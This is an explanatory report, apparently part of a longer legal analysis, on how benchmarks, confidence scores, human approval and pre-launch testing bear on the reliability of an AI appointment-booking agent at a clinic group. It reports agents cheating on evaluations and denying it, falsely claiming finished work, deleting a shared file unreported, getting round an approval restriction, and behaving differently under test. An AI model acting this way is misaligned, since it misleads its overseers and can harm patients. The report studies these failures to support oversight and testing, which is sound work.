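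In the robustness tests, most models coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, though the researchers tried only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. Rewording instructions without changing their meaning caused more trouble. Some models did noticeably worse, and the newest ones were generally only modestly better. One might expect the reverse, since failed connections usually disrupt software more than changes in wording do. The results also suggest that testing an agent on neatly written requests would overstate how well it deals with patients, who all phrase things differently.

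The researchers studied violations by giving the airline agents four rules: make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the right amounts, verify the customer's identity, and resist attempts to get round the airline's policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. They cause purely financial loss, which many victims could recover only under a contract. The newest and most capable models broke the rules much less often than older ones. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, but serious ones occurred occasionally. Recent models also estimated their own success rates more accurately, but were not always better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

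### How far the results can be trusted

The two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and neither involves patients. Rabanser and colleagues built only one agent design for each benchmark, and they accept that other designs could give quite different results. A system provider might build a better or worse agent from the same model. It might improve the agent, for example, by making the software refuse any cancellation until a new slot is confirmed. The researchers also used an AI model to identify violations, so they may have counted some that weren't real and missed others.

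The newest models in the published study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their developers have all since released stronger ones. Buyers should check the researchers' online dashboard for results on the model they are considering. The study's finding that reliability lagged behind accuracy over two years of releases is less likely to go out of date than any single model's score.

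Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. In 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26. Accuracy was significantly higher on these tasks than on the full set, and agents' confidence matched their results better. An agent that solves a task and says so will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. With only 26 tasks, though, each one accounts for nearly four percentage points of an agent's accuracy.

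More than one benchmark has this problem. In a round of reviews, the research group Epoch AI verified one benchmark, found three flawed, and could not judge four more because they came with too little information (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

Cheating makes agents look better than they are, unlike faulty answer keys, which usually make them look worse. Agents sometimes pass a test by exploiting a weakness in it instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. NIST describes one form, "solution contamination", in which an agent finds information it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports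 that all five models cheated in the institute's tests on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not acknowledge it when asked.

Cheating is also hard to count. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspection and AI judges can both be unreliable at detecting it. Efroni therefore plants known loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can automatically detect when an agent uses one.

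### Results from late 2026

An agent that games a test may do something similar at work. A booking agent told to clear a queue of requests, for example, might mark them all as completed without handling them. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs.

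In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The agent at the clinic might take a very similar confident wrong action by removing another patient's appointment to free a slot.

A model's developer is a poor guide to these rates. Gray Swan measured 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, both far below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A clinic group that knows only that its agent "runs on Gemini" can't look up the right figure. It needs its system provider to tell it the exact model and version, and when they change. Small differences between models are less informative because the estimates are uncertain. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be higher or lower than those of several models ranked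 near it.

Other tests measure whether agents can finish whole jobs. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

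Progress is so fast that evidence from 2025 that agents can't do a job is a poor guide to agents on sale at the end of 2026. But even the best agent fell short on more than half of the projects, and the score doesn't distinguish failures that a client would spot at once from those that look finished. That difference is important for a deployer that doesn't plan to check each result.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give several reasons to doubt that ordinary benchmark scores carry over to such work. Benchmark designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and often set the difficulty by what earlier AI could do rather than what people can do. Developers also sometimes train models for the benchmark. In the October round, which tested six models on 11 tasks,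 the top two met about 65% of Epoch's requirements on average.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, a gap buyers would have had no reason to expect from Epoch's general index of benchmark results, where the two are roughly level. But Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so the better model depends on which kind of failure worries the buyer more.

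Epoch's tasks are few and reflect one organisation's standards, so the 17-point gap might not appear elsewhere. The method is still worth copying. A clinic group, for example, can grade an agent's work on its own appointments by the standard it already applies to receptionists.

### Benchmarks as evidence in a negligence claim

Benchmark results are good evidence of the kinds of failure a deployer should have anticipated. By the end of 2026, researchers had publicly shown agents giving different results for the same task, making mistakes when instructions were reworded, charging wrong amounts and taking harmful shortcuts. In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan call agents' unreliability "well known". *RFC AI Agent Security*, a public comment from Princeton, adds that agents fail in these ways even when nobody is attacking them. Even if no clinic manager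 reads such research, it helps a court decide what a reasonable buyer would have asked the system provider.

The heart patient could use this evidence if the clinic group says nobody could have expected its agent to behave erratically after a successful trial, because inconsistency between runs is one of the Princeton study's main findings. The evidence also makes some precautions look reasonable, such as trying the same request several times and in different words, or checking the agent's reports against the diary.

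A benchmark experiment can't establish how often a particular clinic group's agent failed. That rate depends on what patients ask for, how the system provider built the agent, which tools it uses and who checks its work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports that in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone could therefore be far too low for a clinic group whose agents can see one another's work.

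So the patient can't multiply a 4.1% cheating rate by 20,000 requests and allege 820 false bookings a month, and the clinic group can't use a rate of 0.8% to prove that its agent was safe with cardiology appointments. A poor public score for the exact model in the agent would probably hurt the group more than a good score would help it. The group could have acted on a poor score by asking for another model or removing the agent's power to cancel, whereas a good score on different tasks leaves most of the clinic's risks untested.

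The date of each result also matters, because courts judge a defendant by what people knew at the time, as in *Roe v Minister of Health*. Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. If the heart patient called in November, the clinic group couldn't have consulted the tracker, but it could have read the Princeton study. Both sides would need records of the clinic group's own agent handling its patients' requests to establish the failure rate.

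## Stated confidence and human review as checks on wrong actions

A warning about the agent's mistake could have helped the heart patient only if it came before the agent cancelled the appointment or soon afterwards. The warning could have come from the agent, if it reported low confidence whenever it was likely to be wrong, or from a staff member who had to approve the cancellation.

### What a confidence score measures

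Suppose that after each request, the booking agent gives the percentage chance that it handled the request correctly. The clinic group could then send any request rated below 70% to a receptionist. This works only if the agent's confidence is lower when it is wrong.

Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a perfectly calibrated agent states 90% on a thousand requests, it gets 900 of them right. Rabanser and colleagues measure calibration by sorting N tasks into B groups with similar confidence. Group b contains n_b tasks, with an average confidence of c̄_b and a share of right results of ȳ_b. They average the gaps between the two, giving larger groups more weight, and subtract the result from 1:

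$$P_{\text{cal}}=1-\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{y}_b-\bar{c}_b\bigr|$$

Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right actions from wrong ones. To measure it, researchers pair every right action with every wrong one and count how often the right action had the higher confidence:

$$P_{\text{AUROC}}=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right action had the higher confidence}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong action}}$$

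By convention, ties count as half. An agent that is always more confident in its right actions than in its wrong ones scores 1, and one that picks its percentages at random scores about 0.5.

The Brier score reflects both properties. For each of T tasks, c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the agent was right and 0 if it was wrong. The ordinary Brier score is the average of (c − y)², so lower is better. Rabanser and colleagues subtract it from 1 to make higher better:

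$$P_{\text{brier}}=1-\frac{(c_1-y_1)^2+(c_2-y_2)^2+\cdots+(c_T-y_T)^2}{T}$$

Suppose two agents each handle 100 requests and get 80 right. Agent A states 80% confidence every time. Agent B states 95% confidence on 80 requests and gets 76 of them right. It states 20% confidence on the other 20 and gets 4 right.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Calibration | 1 | 1 |
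| Discrimination | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Brier score, subtracted from 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Mistakes a receptionist finds by checking the 20 least confident requests | About 4 | 16 |

Both agents are perfectly calibrated, but agent A's confidence never shows which actions are wrong. It gives every request the same score, so the receptionist can only pick 20 at random. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any system that always states its average success rate.

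A good Brier score can hide the problem too. An agent that is right 99% of the time and always states 99% confidence scores 0.99 on the Princeton version, even though its stated confidence is no help in finding its mistakes. A clinic group should therefore ask its system provider for the discrimination score separately.

In the Princeton study, calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks, but not noticeably on GAIA, the test of general assistants. Some of the newest models did worse there than older ones. The airline result is encouraging for a booking agent, which does similar work, but it comes from only 26 tasks, so the clinic group would still have to check whether its own agent's confidence falls when it mishandles a cancellation.

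### Overconfident agents

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents built on three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent, running on the same model, then reviewed each repair and estimated the chance that it worked.

| Model | Average estimate | Repairs that worked | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
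| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The estimates were far too high and distinguished good repairs from bad ones barely better than chance. Estimates that agents made before anyone attempted the repair tended to be slightly better at this, although the sample was too small to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished repair can look plausible enough to distract from how hard the task was. In one case, an agent put the chance of success at 45% before the repair, because it depended on a technical name the agent couldn't look up. The reviewing agent estimated 82% after the repair, which had failed.

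Instructing the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, reduced its overconfidence. The share of failed repairs that it rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. With GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs about equally, so it didn't help distinguish them.

A deployer can also correct overconfidence by recalibrating, which means comparing past estimates with results and adjusting new estimates to match. This removed nearly all of GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error. But if recalibration turns every 73% into 35%, the estimates are more accurate and a supplier could truthfully advertise the agent as well calibrated, yet the deployer still doesn't know which repairs to check.

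A second opinion from another model may not help much either. When the three models predicted in advance whether each repair would succeed, they agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, but concluded that their confidence was still useful for ranking actions. Its agents did different tasks, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. Developers have also replaced all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. The clinic group therefore can't tell from these studies whether its own agent's confidence is useful.

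### False reports of finished work

Staff and patients usually see a closing message, not a percentage. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such messages match what the agents did. The researchers asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service, and to report how much they had covered. Every set was small enough for the model to take in at once. They then compared each report with the log of the agent's actions, counting a file as opened even if the agent had seen only one line of it.

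Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading. Most of the misleading reports claimed a complete review, and the rest didn't mention the unopened files. Across the 12 models, the rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed 77%, but anyone reading their reports would have known to look further.

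These rates would probably overstate the problem for a booking agent handling one short request. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding jobs, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the figures to all work done by agents. The clinic group would be closer to their conditions if it told its agent to clear a backlog of 300 requests overnight.

Agents have also made false reports in less controlled settings. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had their own email accounts and files, often trying to make them fail. Some agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible.

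A deployer might have another AI model read the agent's conversations and flag false claims of success. Advani tried this with five models and several sets of instructions. The best version caught only 13% of the false claims when allowed to flag a tenth of the runs for human review. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the job. A much simpler program that looked for telltale words caught 72%, though half of its flags were false alarms and it did worse when moved from airline conversations to retail ones.

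Yang and colleagues had more success by checking reports against records. Their detector uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out each claim in a coding agent's report and look for evidence in the log of what the agent did. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 80% when it was given the report and the log and simply asked to find any unfaithful claims. Advani used older models and different tasks, so the two studies are only roughly comparable, but both suggest that how a report reads is a poor guide to whether it is true.

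For the clinic group, the appointment diary is better evidence than either the report or the log. In Advani's study, false successes made up nearly half of the failures on airline and retail tasks, but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani's hypothesis is that this check may explain the difference, but only the telecom tasks had it, and they could have differed in other respects. If so, letting patients see their appointments online could reduce the number of failures that go unnoticed.

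### What people miss when they approve

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them. A receptionist makes the first kind by approving a cancellation the agent suggested even though the patient's notes are marked urgent, and the second by not ringing the patient because the agent raised no alert.

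The review article *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

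Those radiologists were experts looking directly at the evidence, so a receptionist who sees only a summary might do even worse. But the AI system was fictitious, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a far higher error rate than a deployer would normally tolerate, so we can't use the experiment to predict how often staff would miss an agent's mistakes. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that wrong AI advice also made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without help. It adds that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to check, and that explanations of its reasoning don't consistently help.

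People who supervise agents have a similar problem. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but when faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the fault and remained highly confident. Many did check something, but their checks were too general to reveal the fault. The heart patient's cancellation was a silent fault of this kind.

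*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 people in each, on an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, one participant asked the agent to order a pizza and side dishes. The agent logged that it had put three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. For the last study, the researchers designed a display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, participants found errors faster, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

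### Why frequent prompts weaken review

Some agents ask for permission before each potentially risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless steps that a careful reviewer would also approve, so the figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

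In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

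Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most permission prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that repetition makes people less careful. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, some people similarly described checking an agent's work at first and then relaxing once it had done well a few times.

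Each correct action gives the reviewer more reason to expect the next one to be correct. If receptionists had to approve all 20,000 of the clinic group's monthly requests, and the agent was right 99% of the time, they would rarely see a mistake. At 30 seconds each, the approvals would take about 167 hours a month, roughly a full-time job, and the receptionists would be under constant pressure to go faster.

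People may also turn approval prompts off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks. A deployer that requires approval for every action could therefore end up with less review than one that requires it only for some, unless the deployer prevents staff from changing the setting.

### Fewer approvals, with more time for each

IMDA's working group in Singapore discussed a graduated approach to oversight. Staff would monitor routine, low-risk tasks and step in only when something looked wrong, while a person would have to authorise more significant decisions. The group saw this as a response to how hard it is to keep human review meaningful as agents do faster and more complex work.

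At the clinic, the agent could move eye tests by itself but would need a receptionist's approval to cancel an urgent follow-up. Suppose 600 of the 20,000 monthly requests are for such cancellations. Spending three minutes on each would take a receptionist 30 hours, less than a fifth of the time needed to glance at all 20,000. If the agent got 1% of the 600 wrong and the receptionist caught half of the mistakes, three patients a month would keep appointments they would otherwise have lost.

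The main argument for keeping human approval despite the experiments is that a reviewer who misses many mistakes can still be worth paying for if each mistake could cause a heart attack. Even Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Rabanser and colleagues credit human review with allowing programmers to widely adopt imperfect coding assistants.

Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to well-chosen approval requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting a job, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. People may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how many errors they catch. In Dissanayake and colleagues' interviews, people said they check more carefully when the stakes are high and less so when they are in a hurry.

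But people's reports of their own vigilance are weak evidence, since participants in the same researchers' experiment were confident about code they had not checked properly. The receptionist's 50% success rate is also only an assumption. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on overseeing AI is largely theory and controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks. A clinic group that adopts graduated oversight would have to measure how many mistakes its own staff catch.

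The approval screen should show the reviewer the facts as well as the agent's account of them. For an urgent follow-up, it should show the existing appointment, the reason for the urgency and the proposed replacement, all taken directly from the clinic's records. If there is no replacement, the screen should show that clearly, because people are much better at noticing visible failures than silent ones.

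The clinic group also needs software that prevents the agent from acting without approval, because an instruction to ask first isn't enough. A member of IMDA's working group described an agent that had fixed a fault in a company's software but needed the head of engineering's authorisation to release the fix. The head of engineering was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way round the restriction.

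Staff can check routine actions afterwards, for example by using the nightly list of appointments cancelled but not rebooked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they work. This is convincing for payments and deletions, which may be impossible to reverse by the evening, but less so for a cancelled eye test, which the clinic can rebook the next morning if staff check the diary itself rather than rely on the agent's report.

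### What a score or a signature proves

If the booking agent stated 95% confidence when it cancelled the heart patient's appointment, that score would be a weak defence for a clinic group that had never compared the agent's scores with the diary. A group that had compared them, using its own requests and the current version of the agent, could reasonably use the scores to decide which requests staff should check first. It still couldn't treat the others as correct, because Agent B got four requests wrong while stating 95% confidence.

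Low confidence scores are a greater legal risk for the group. If the agent recorded 20% confidence and the software still let the cancellation go ahead, the patient could argue that the group ignored a warning in its own records.

A receptionist's approval shows that someone had a chance to stop the action, but not necessarily that they checked it carefully. Someone who approved 400 requests in an hour spent nine seconds on each on average, and a court might well conclude that the review was a formality. The group would have a better case if its records showed what the receptionist saw and how long they took, and if the receptionist had caught most of the mistakes that managers planted to test the process.

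The weakness of human review can also make the patient's claim harder to prove. In negligence, a claimant normally has to show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. If the patient's only complaint is that nobody approved the cancellation, the clinic group could cite the experiments and argue that a receptionist would probably have approved it anyway. The patient would do better to argue that the group should have compared the agent's reports with the diary every night, provided the appointment could still have been rebooked the next morning.

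## A deployer's own tests before launch

The clinic group could have compared its agent's reports with the diary before launch, without waiting for a real appointment to go missing. It could have used a copy of the diary and requests that its receptionists had already dealt with. Published scores can't show how an agent handles a diary in which cardiology and physiotherapy use different booking codes. The group's own tests would cover the combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that its patients would encounter.

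The tests would also show how the agent fails. If the group finds that its agent cancels the old appointment before booking the new one, it can ask the system provider to reverse the order. This change is worth making even if the group doesn't know the exact failure rate.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

Before running any tests, the group has to write down what the agent must never do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), guidance that Australia's cyber security agency wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, recommends explicit "do-not-do" rules. For the booking agent, they might be:

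- Never cancel an appointment before confirming its replacement, unless the patient only wants to cancel.
- Never move or cancel an urgent follow-up without a receptionist's approval.
- Never tell one patient about another patient's appointments.
- Never report a change that the diary doesn't show.

An agent can complete a task and still break one of these rules. If it cancels first and then books successfully, the final diary is correct, and a program that checks only the diary will pass the agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which is separate from the Singapore authority's paper on liability, therefore advises deployers to test the whole sequence of steps. It distinguishes between completing the task, following the organisation's procedures, coping with errors and unusual cases, and using the right tools with the right inputs in the right order.

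The group should also decide in advance what result would stop the launch. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves the test environment. If managers set the threshold after seeing the results, they may be tempted to pick one the agent has already passed. One unapproved cancellation of an urgent follow-up should halt the launch until somebody has explained it, even if the agent handled the other 299 requests perfectly.

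### Testing in a copy of the diary

A sandbox is a copy of a system in which an agent's actions have no effect outside the copy. The clinic group restores the copied diary to how it stood when a past patient called, gives the agent that patient's request and compares the result with the correct one. The receptionist's response at the time is a good first guess at the correct result, but someone should check it because receptionists make mistakes. IMDA advises making the test environment as realistic as possible without giving the agent early access to tools that affect the real world. In the clinic's sandbox, the messaging tool should work normally but send nothing to real patients.

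IMDA describes two tests that the group could adapt. In one, City Developments, a Singapore property company, worried that an internal agent might leak data between departments. Testers from the consultancy Knovel Engineering used seven accounts with different access rights and asked increasingly indirect questions about business areas those accounts weren't allowed to see. They then compared the answers with those authorised users received. A tester at the clinic could similarly pose as one patient and try to find out when a neighbour is seeing the cardiologist.

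The other test involved an agent that filled in applications for social assistance. In many cases it included personal details that the application didn't need. The agent's logs showed why, which a pass-or-fail result would not have done. The agent sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include all the information it had, which suggested that more specific instructions could help.

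Each case needs several runs, because an agent can handle the same case differently each time. Five runs will usually miss a fault that appears one time in ten, and even twenty runs will miss it 12% of the time. Twenty runs of every case may be too many to check, so the group could reserve them for the most dangerous cases, such as moving an urgent follow-up from one clinic to another.

The group should then reword the requests, ideally using phrases from its own call recordings. A model can generate more versions, as in the Princeton study, but someone has to check that they still mean the same thing. For example, "Can you move it back a week?" could mean a week earlier or a week later, and a good agent would ask which. If the answer key uses the later date, an agent that guesses "later" will pass, but one that asks may fail.

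Finally, the testers should cause faults deliberately. The Princeton researchers injected faults at random, but a deployer can time them for the most dangerous moment. The clinic's testers could let the agent cancel an appointment and then make the diary reject the new booking. The agent passes if it restores the old appointment, or tells the patient and the staff that the job is unfinished. If it reports success, the testers have reproduced the heart patient's case without harming anyone. They could also test what happens when the diary accepts a booking but doesn't save it, or when a receptionist takes the last slot while the agent is still talking to the patient.

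### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose the agent passes all n of its tests. If its true failure rate is p, and one test doesn't affect another, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the more surprising a clean result would be. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

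When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent passes n tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of n tests would have no failures. The true rate may be far lower than 3/n, but the tests can't establish that.

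The table applies the rule to the clinic group's 20,000 monthly requests. The last column uses an assumed true failure rate of one in 4,000 requests, or five failures a month.

| Tests, all clean | Failure rate could still be | Errors a month at that rate | Chance that the tests miss a 1-in-4,000 fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 600 | 98% |
| 300 | 1% | 200 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60 | 78% |
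| 3,000 | 0.1% | 20 | 47% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 5 | 5% |

The agent could still be making 200 errors a month after passing all 300 tests, a result that would look thorough to the group's managers. If it made only five errors a month, 300 tests would find none of them about 93% of the time. The group would need about 12,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A computer can run that many fairly easily, but finding 12,000 different requests and working out the correct result for each is much harder.

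If one test fails, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so a single failure in 300 tests is compatible with a failure rate as high as 1.6%. If the provider then fixes the fault, the group has to start counting again, because the other 299 tests were of the agent before the fix.

### When the arithmetic fails

The rule of three assumes that every test is independent. If the clinic group runs 60 past requests five times each, it has 300 results but only 60 different requests. If the agent always treats the same request in the same way, the four extra runs add nothing, and the limit is 3/60, or 5%, which would mean up to 1,000 errors a month. If its mistakes are completely random, the limit is 3/300, or 1%. Most agents probably fall between the two. ExecutiveGov, reporting on statistical guidance from NIST, says that generalised linear mixed models (GLMMs) can quantify the uncertainty in test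 results more precisely, if evaluators specify them correctly. These models can account for repeated results from the same task. A clinic without a statistician could count each request once.

The test cases also have to resemble the requests the agent will receive. About 600 of the group's 20,000 monthly requests are to cancel urgent follow-ups, so a random sample of 300 would contain about nine. Passing all nine would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% on urgent cancellations, or about 170 failures a month. (This figure comes from the exact formula because 3/n is too rough for so few tests.) The group would learn much more about the danger to heart patients by running 300 tests on urgent cancellations alone. If the agent passed them all, the limit would fall to 1%, or six failures a month.

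Past requests can also mislead if the system provider has used them to improve the agent, because the provider may have fixed all the faults those requests reveal but no others. The group should keep some cases back and use them only for the final measurement.

The deployer also needs a way to recognise failures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) explains in its best-practice guide that automated tests often use a language model as the grader because it can mark large numbers of results consistently. But a consistent grader can make the same mistake every time. If it recognises only half of all failures, the limit on the failure rate doubles, so 300 tests with no detected failures still allow a rate of up to 2%. The AI judges in Advani's study missed most false claims of success. IMDA suggests using fixed rules to check structured steps and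 a model or a person to assess the agent's reasoning. For the booking agent, a program can compare the diary before and after each test, and a person can read a sample of the conversations that the program passed.

Agents may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. ASD's ACSC warns that agents "may change their behaviour when evaluations are underway" and can adapt it to achieve good results. If an agent does this, passing every test would show only how it behaves during tests, and running more tests wouldn't help. The warning, from several governments' cyber security agencies, is general and gives no figure for how often this happens, so the clinic group can't use it to work out how much to discount its results. A routine request to move an eye test probably gives an agent little sign that it is being tested, unless the data is obviously artificial, such as a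 patient named "Test Patient 7" in an otherwise empty diary.

The agencies recommend varying the conditions and timing of tests. A deployer can also compare the agent's failure rate in the sandbox with its rate on similar live requests. If the agent fails much more often on live requests, it may have recognised the tests, or the tests may have been too easy. The deployer might never find out which, but it would know not to rely on the sandbox figure.

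### Shadow running

In shadow running, the agent receives live requests and proposes what to do, but staff do the work. This gives the clinic group thousands of real cases for testing the agent. IMDA describes a similar arrangement, "agent proposes, human operates", as one of its levels of human involvement.

Shadow running is a better test if receptionists deal with each request before they see the agent's proposal. If they see it first, automation bias may lead them to copy a wrong proposal into the diary. That could harm the patient, and the group's records would show that the agent and the receptionist agreed.

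Software can then compare the two and send only the differences to a reviewer. If they differ on 5% of requests, the reviewer has 1,000 cases a month, which would take about 33 hours at two minutes each. Most of the differences will probably be harmless, such as a different free slot on the same morning. After dismissing 200 of these, a reviewer may easily dismiss a real mistake too.

If the agent fails once in 4,000 requests, a month of shadow running should produce about five errors, with less than a 1% chance of producing none. But reviewers who recognise only one error in five would find one on average, and would find none in 37% of such months. Before relying on a month with no reported errors, the group could slip some known errors into the reviewers' queue to see how many they catch.

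Even 20,000 requests may reveal little about how the agent handles rare but dangerous ones. If the five errors were equally likely to fall on any request, there is about an 86% chance that none of them involves an urgent cancellation. The reviewers might still find the underlying fault through a routine error, since an agent that forgets to rebook an eye test could also forget to rebook a heart patient.

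Shadow running can't show what happens when the agent's actions take effect. If the heart patient's agent failed because the diary accepted the cancellation and then rejected the new booking, shadow running would have missed the fault. The agent would have proposed a sensible move, the receptionist would have made the same one, and the software would have recorded a match. The group therefore also needs the sandbox tests with injected faults.

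### Staged release and retesting

When the agent starts making real changes, the clinic group can limit the harm it could do by releasing it gradually. IMDA suggests controlling the release through who uses the agent, which tools it has and which systems it can access. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, followed this approach with coding agents from October 2025. At first, only its own employees could use them, only on non-critical systems, and without connections to outside tools. It built central logging and further controls before starting to offer the agents to other agencies.

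The clinic group's stages might look like this.

| Stage | What the agent can change | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | A copy of the diary | Compare each result with the correct one |
| Shadow running | Nothing | Handle every request and review the differences |
| First release | Routine appointments at one clinic | Check every change against the diary the same day |
| Wider release | Routine appointments at all clinics | Check a nightly list of cancellations without rebookings, and sample the rest |

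In every stage after the sandbox, urgent follow-ups stay with the receptionists or need their approval. ASD's ACSC advises using results from live operation to decide when to expand or reduce an agent's access. The group should decide in advance what would send the agent back a stage, because withdrawing it becomes harder once the clinics have cut reception staff.

A first release without errors is weak evidence of reliability. If the first clinic handles 2,000 requests a month, an agent that fails on average once in 4,000 requests has a 61% chance of completing the month without an error. Starting at one clinic is useful mainly because it exposes fewer patients to any fault that the earlier tests missed.

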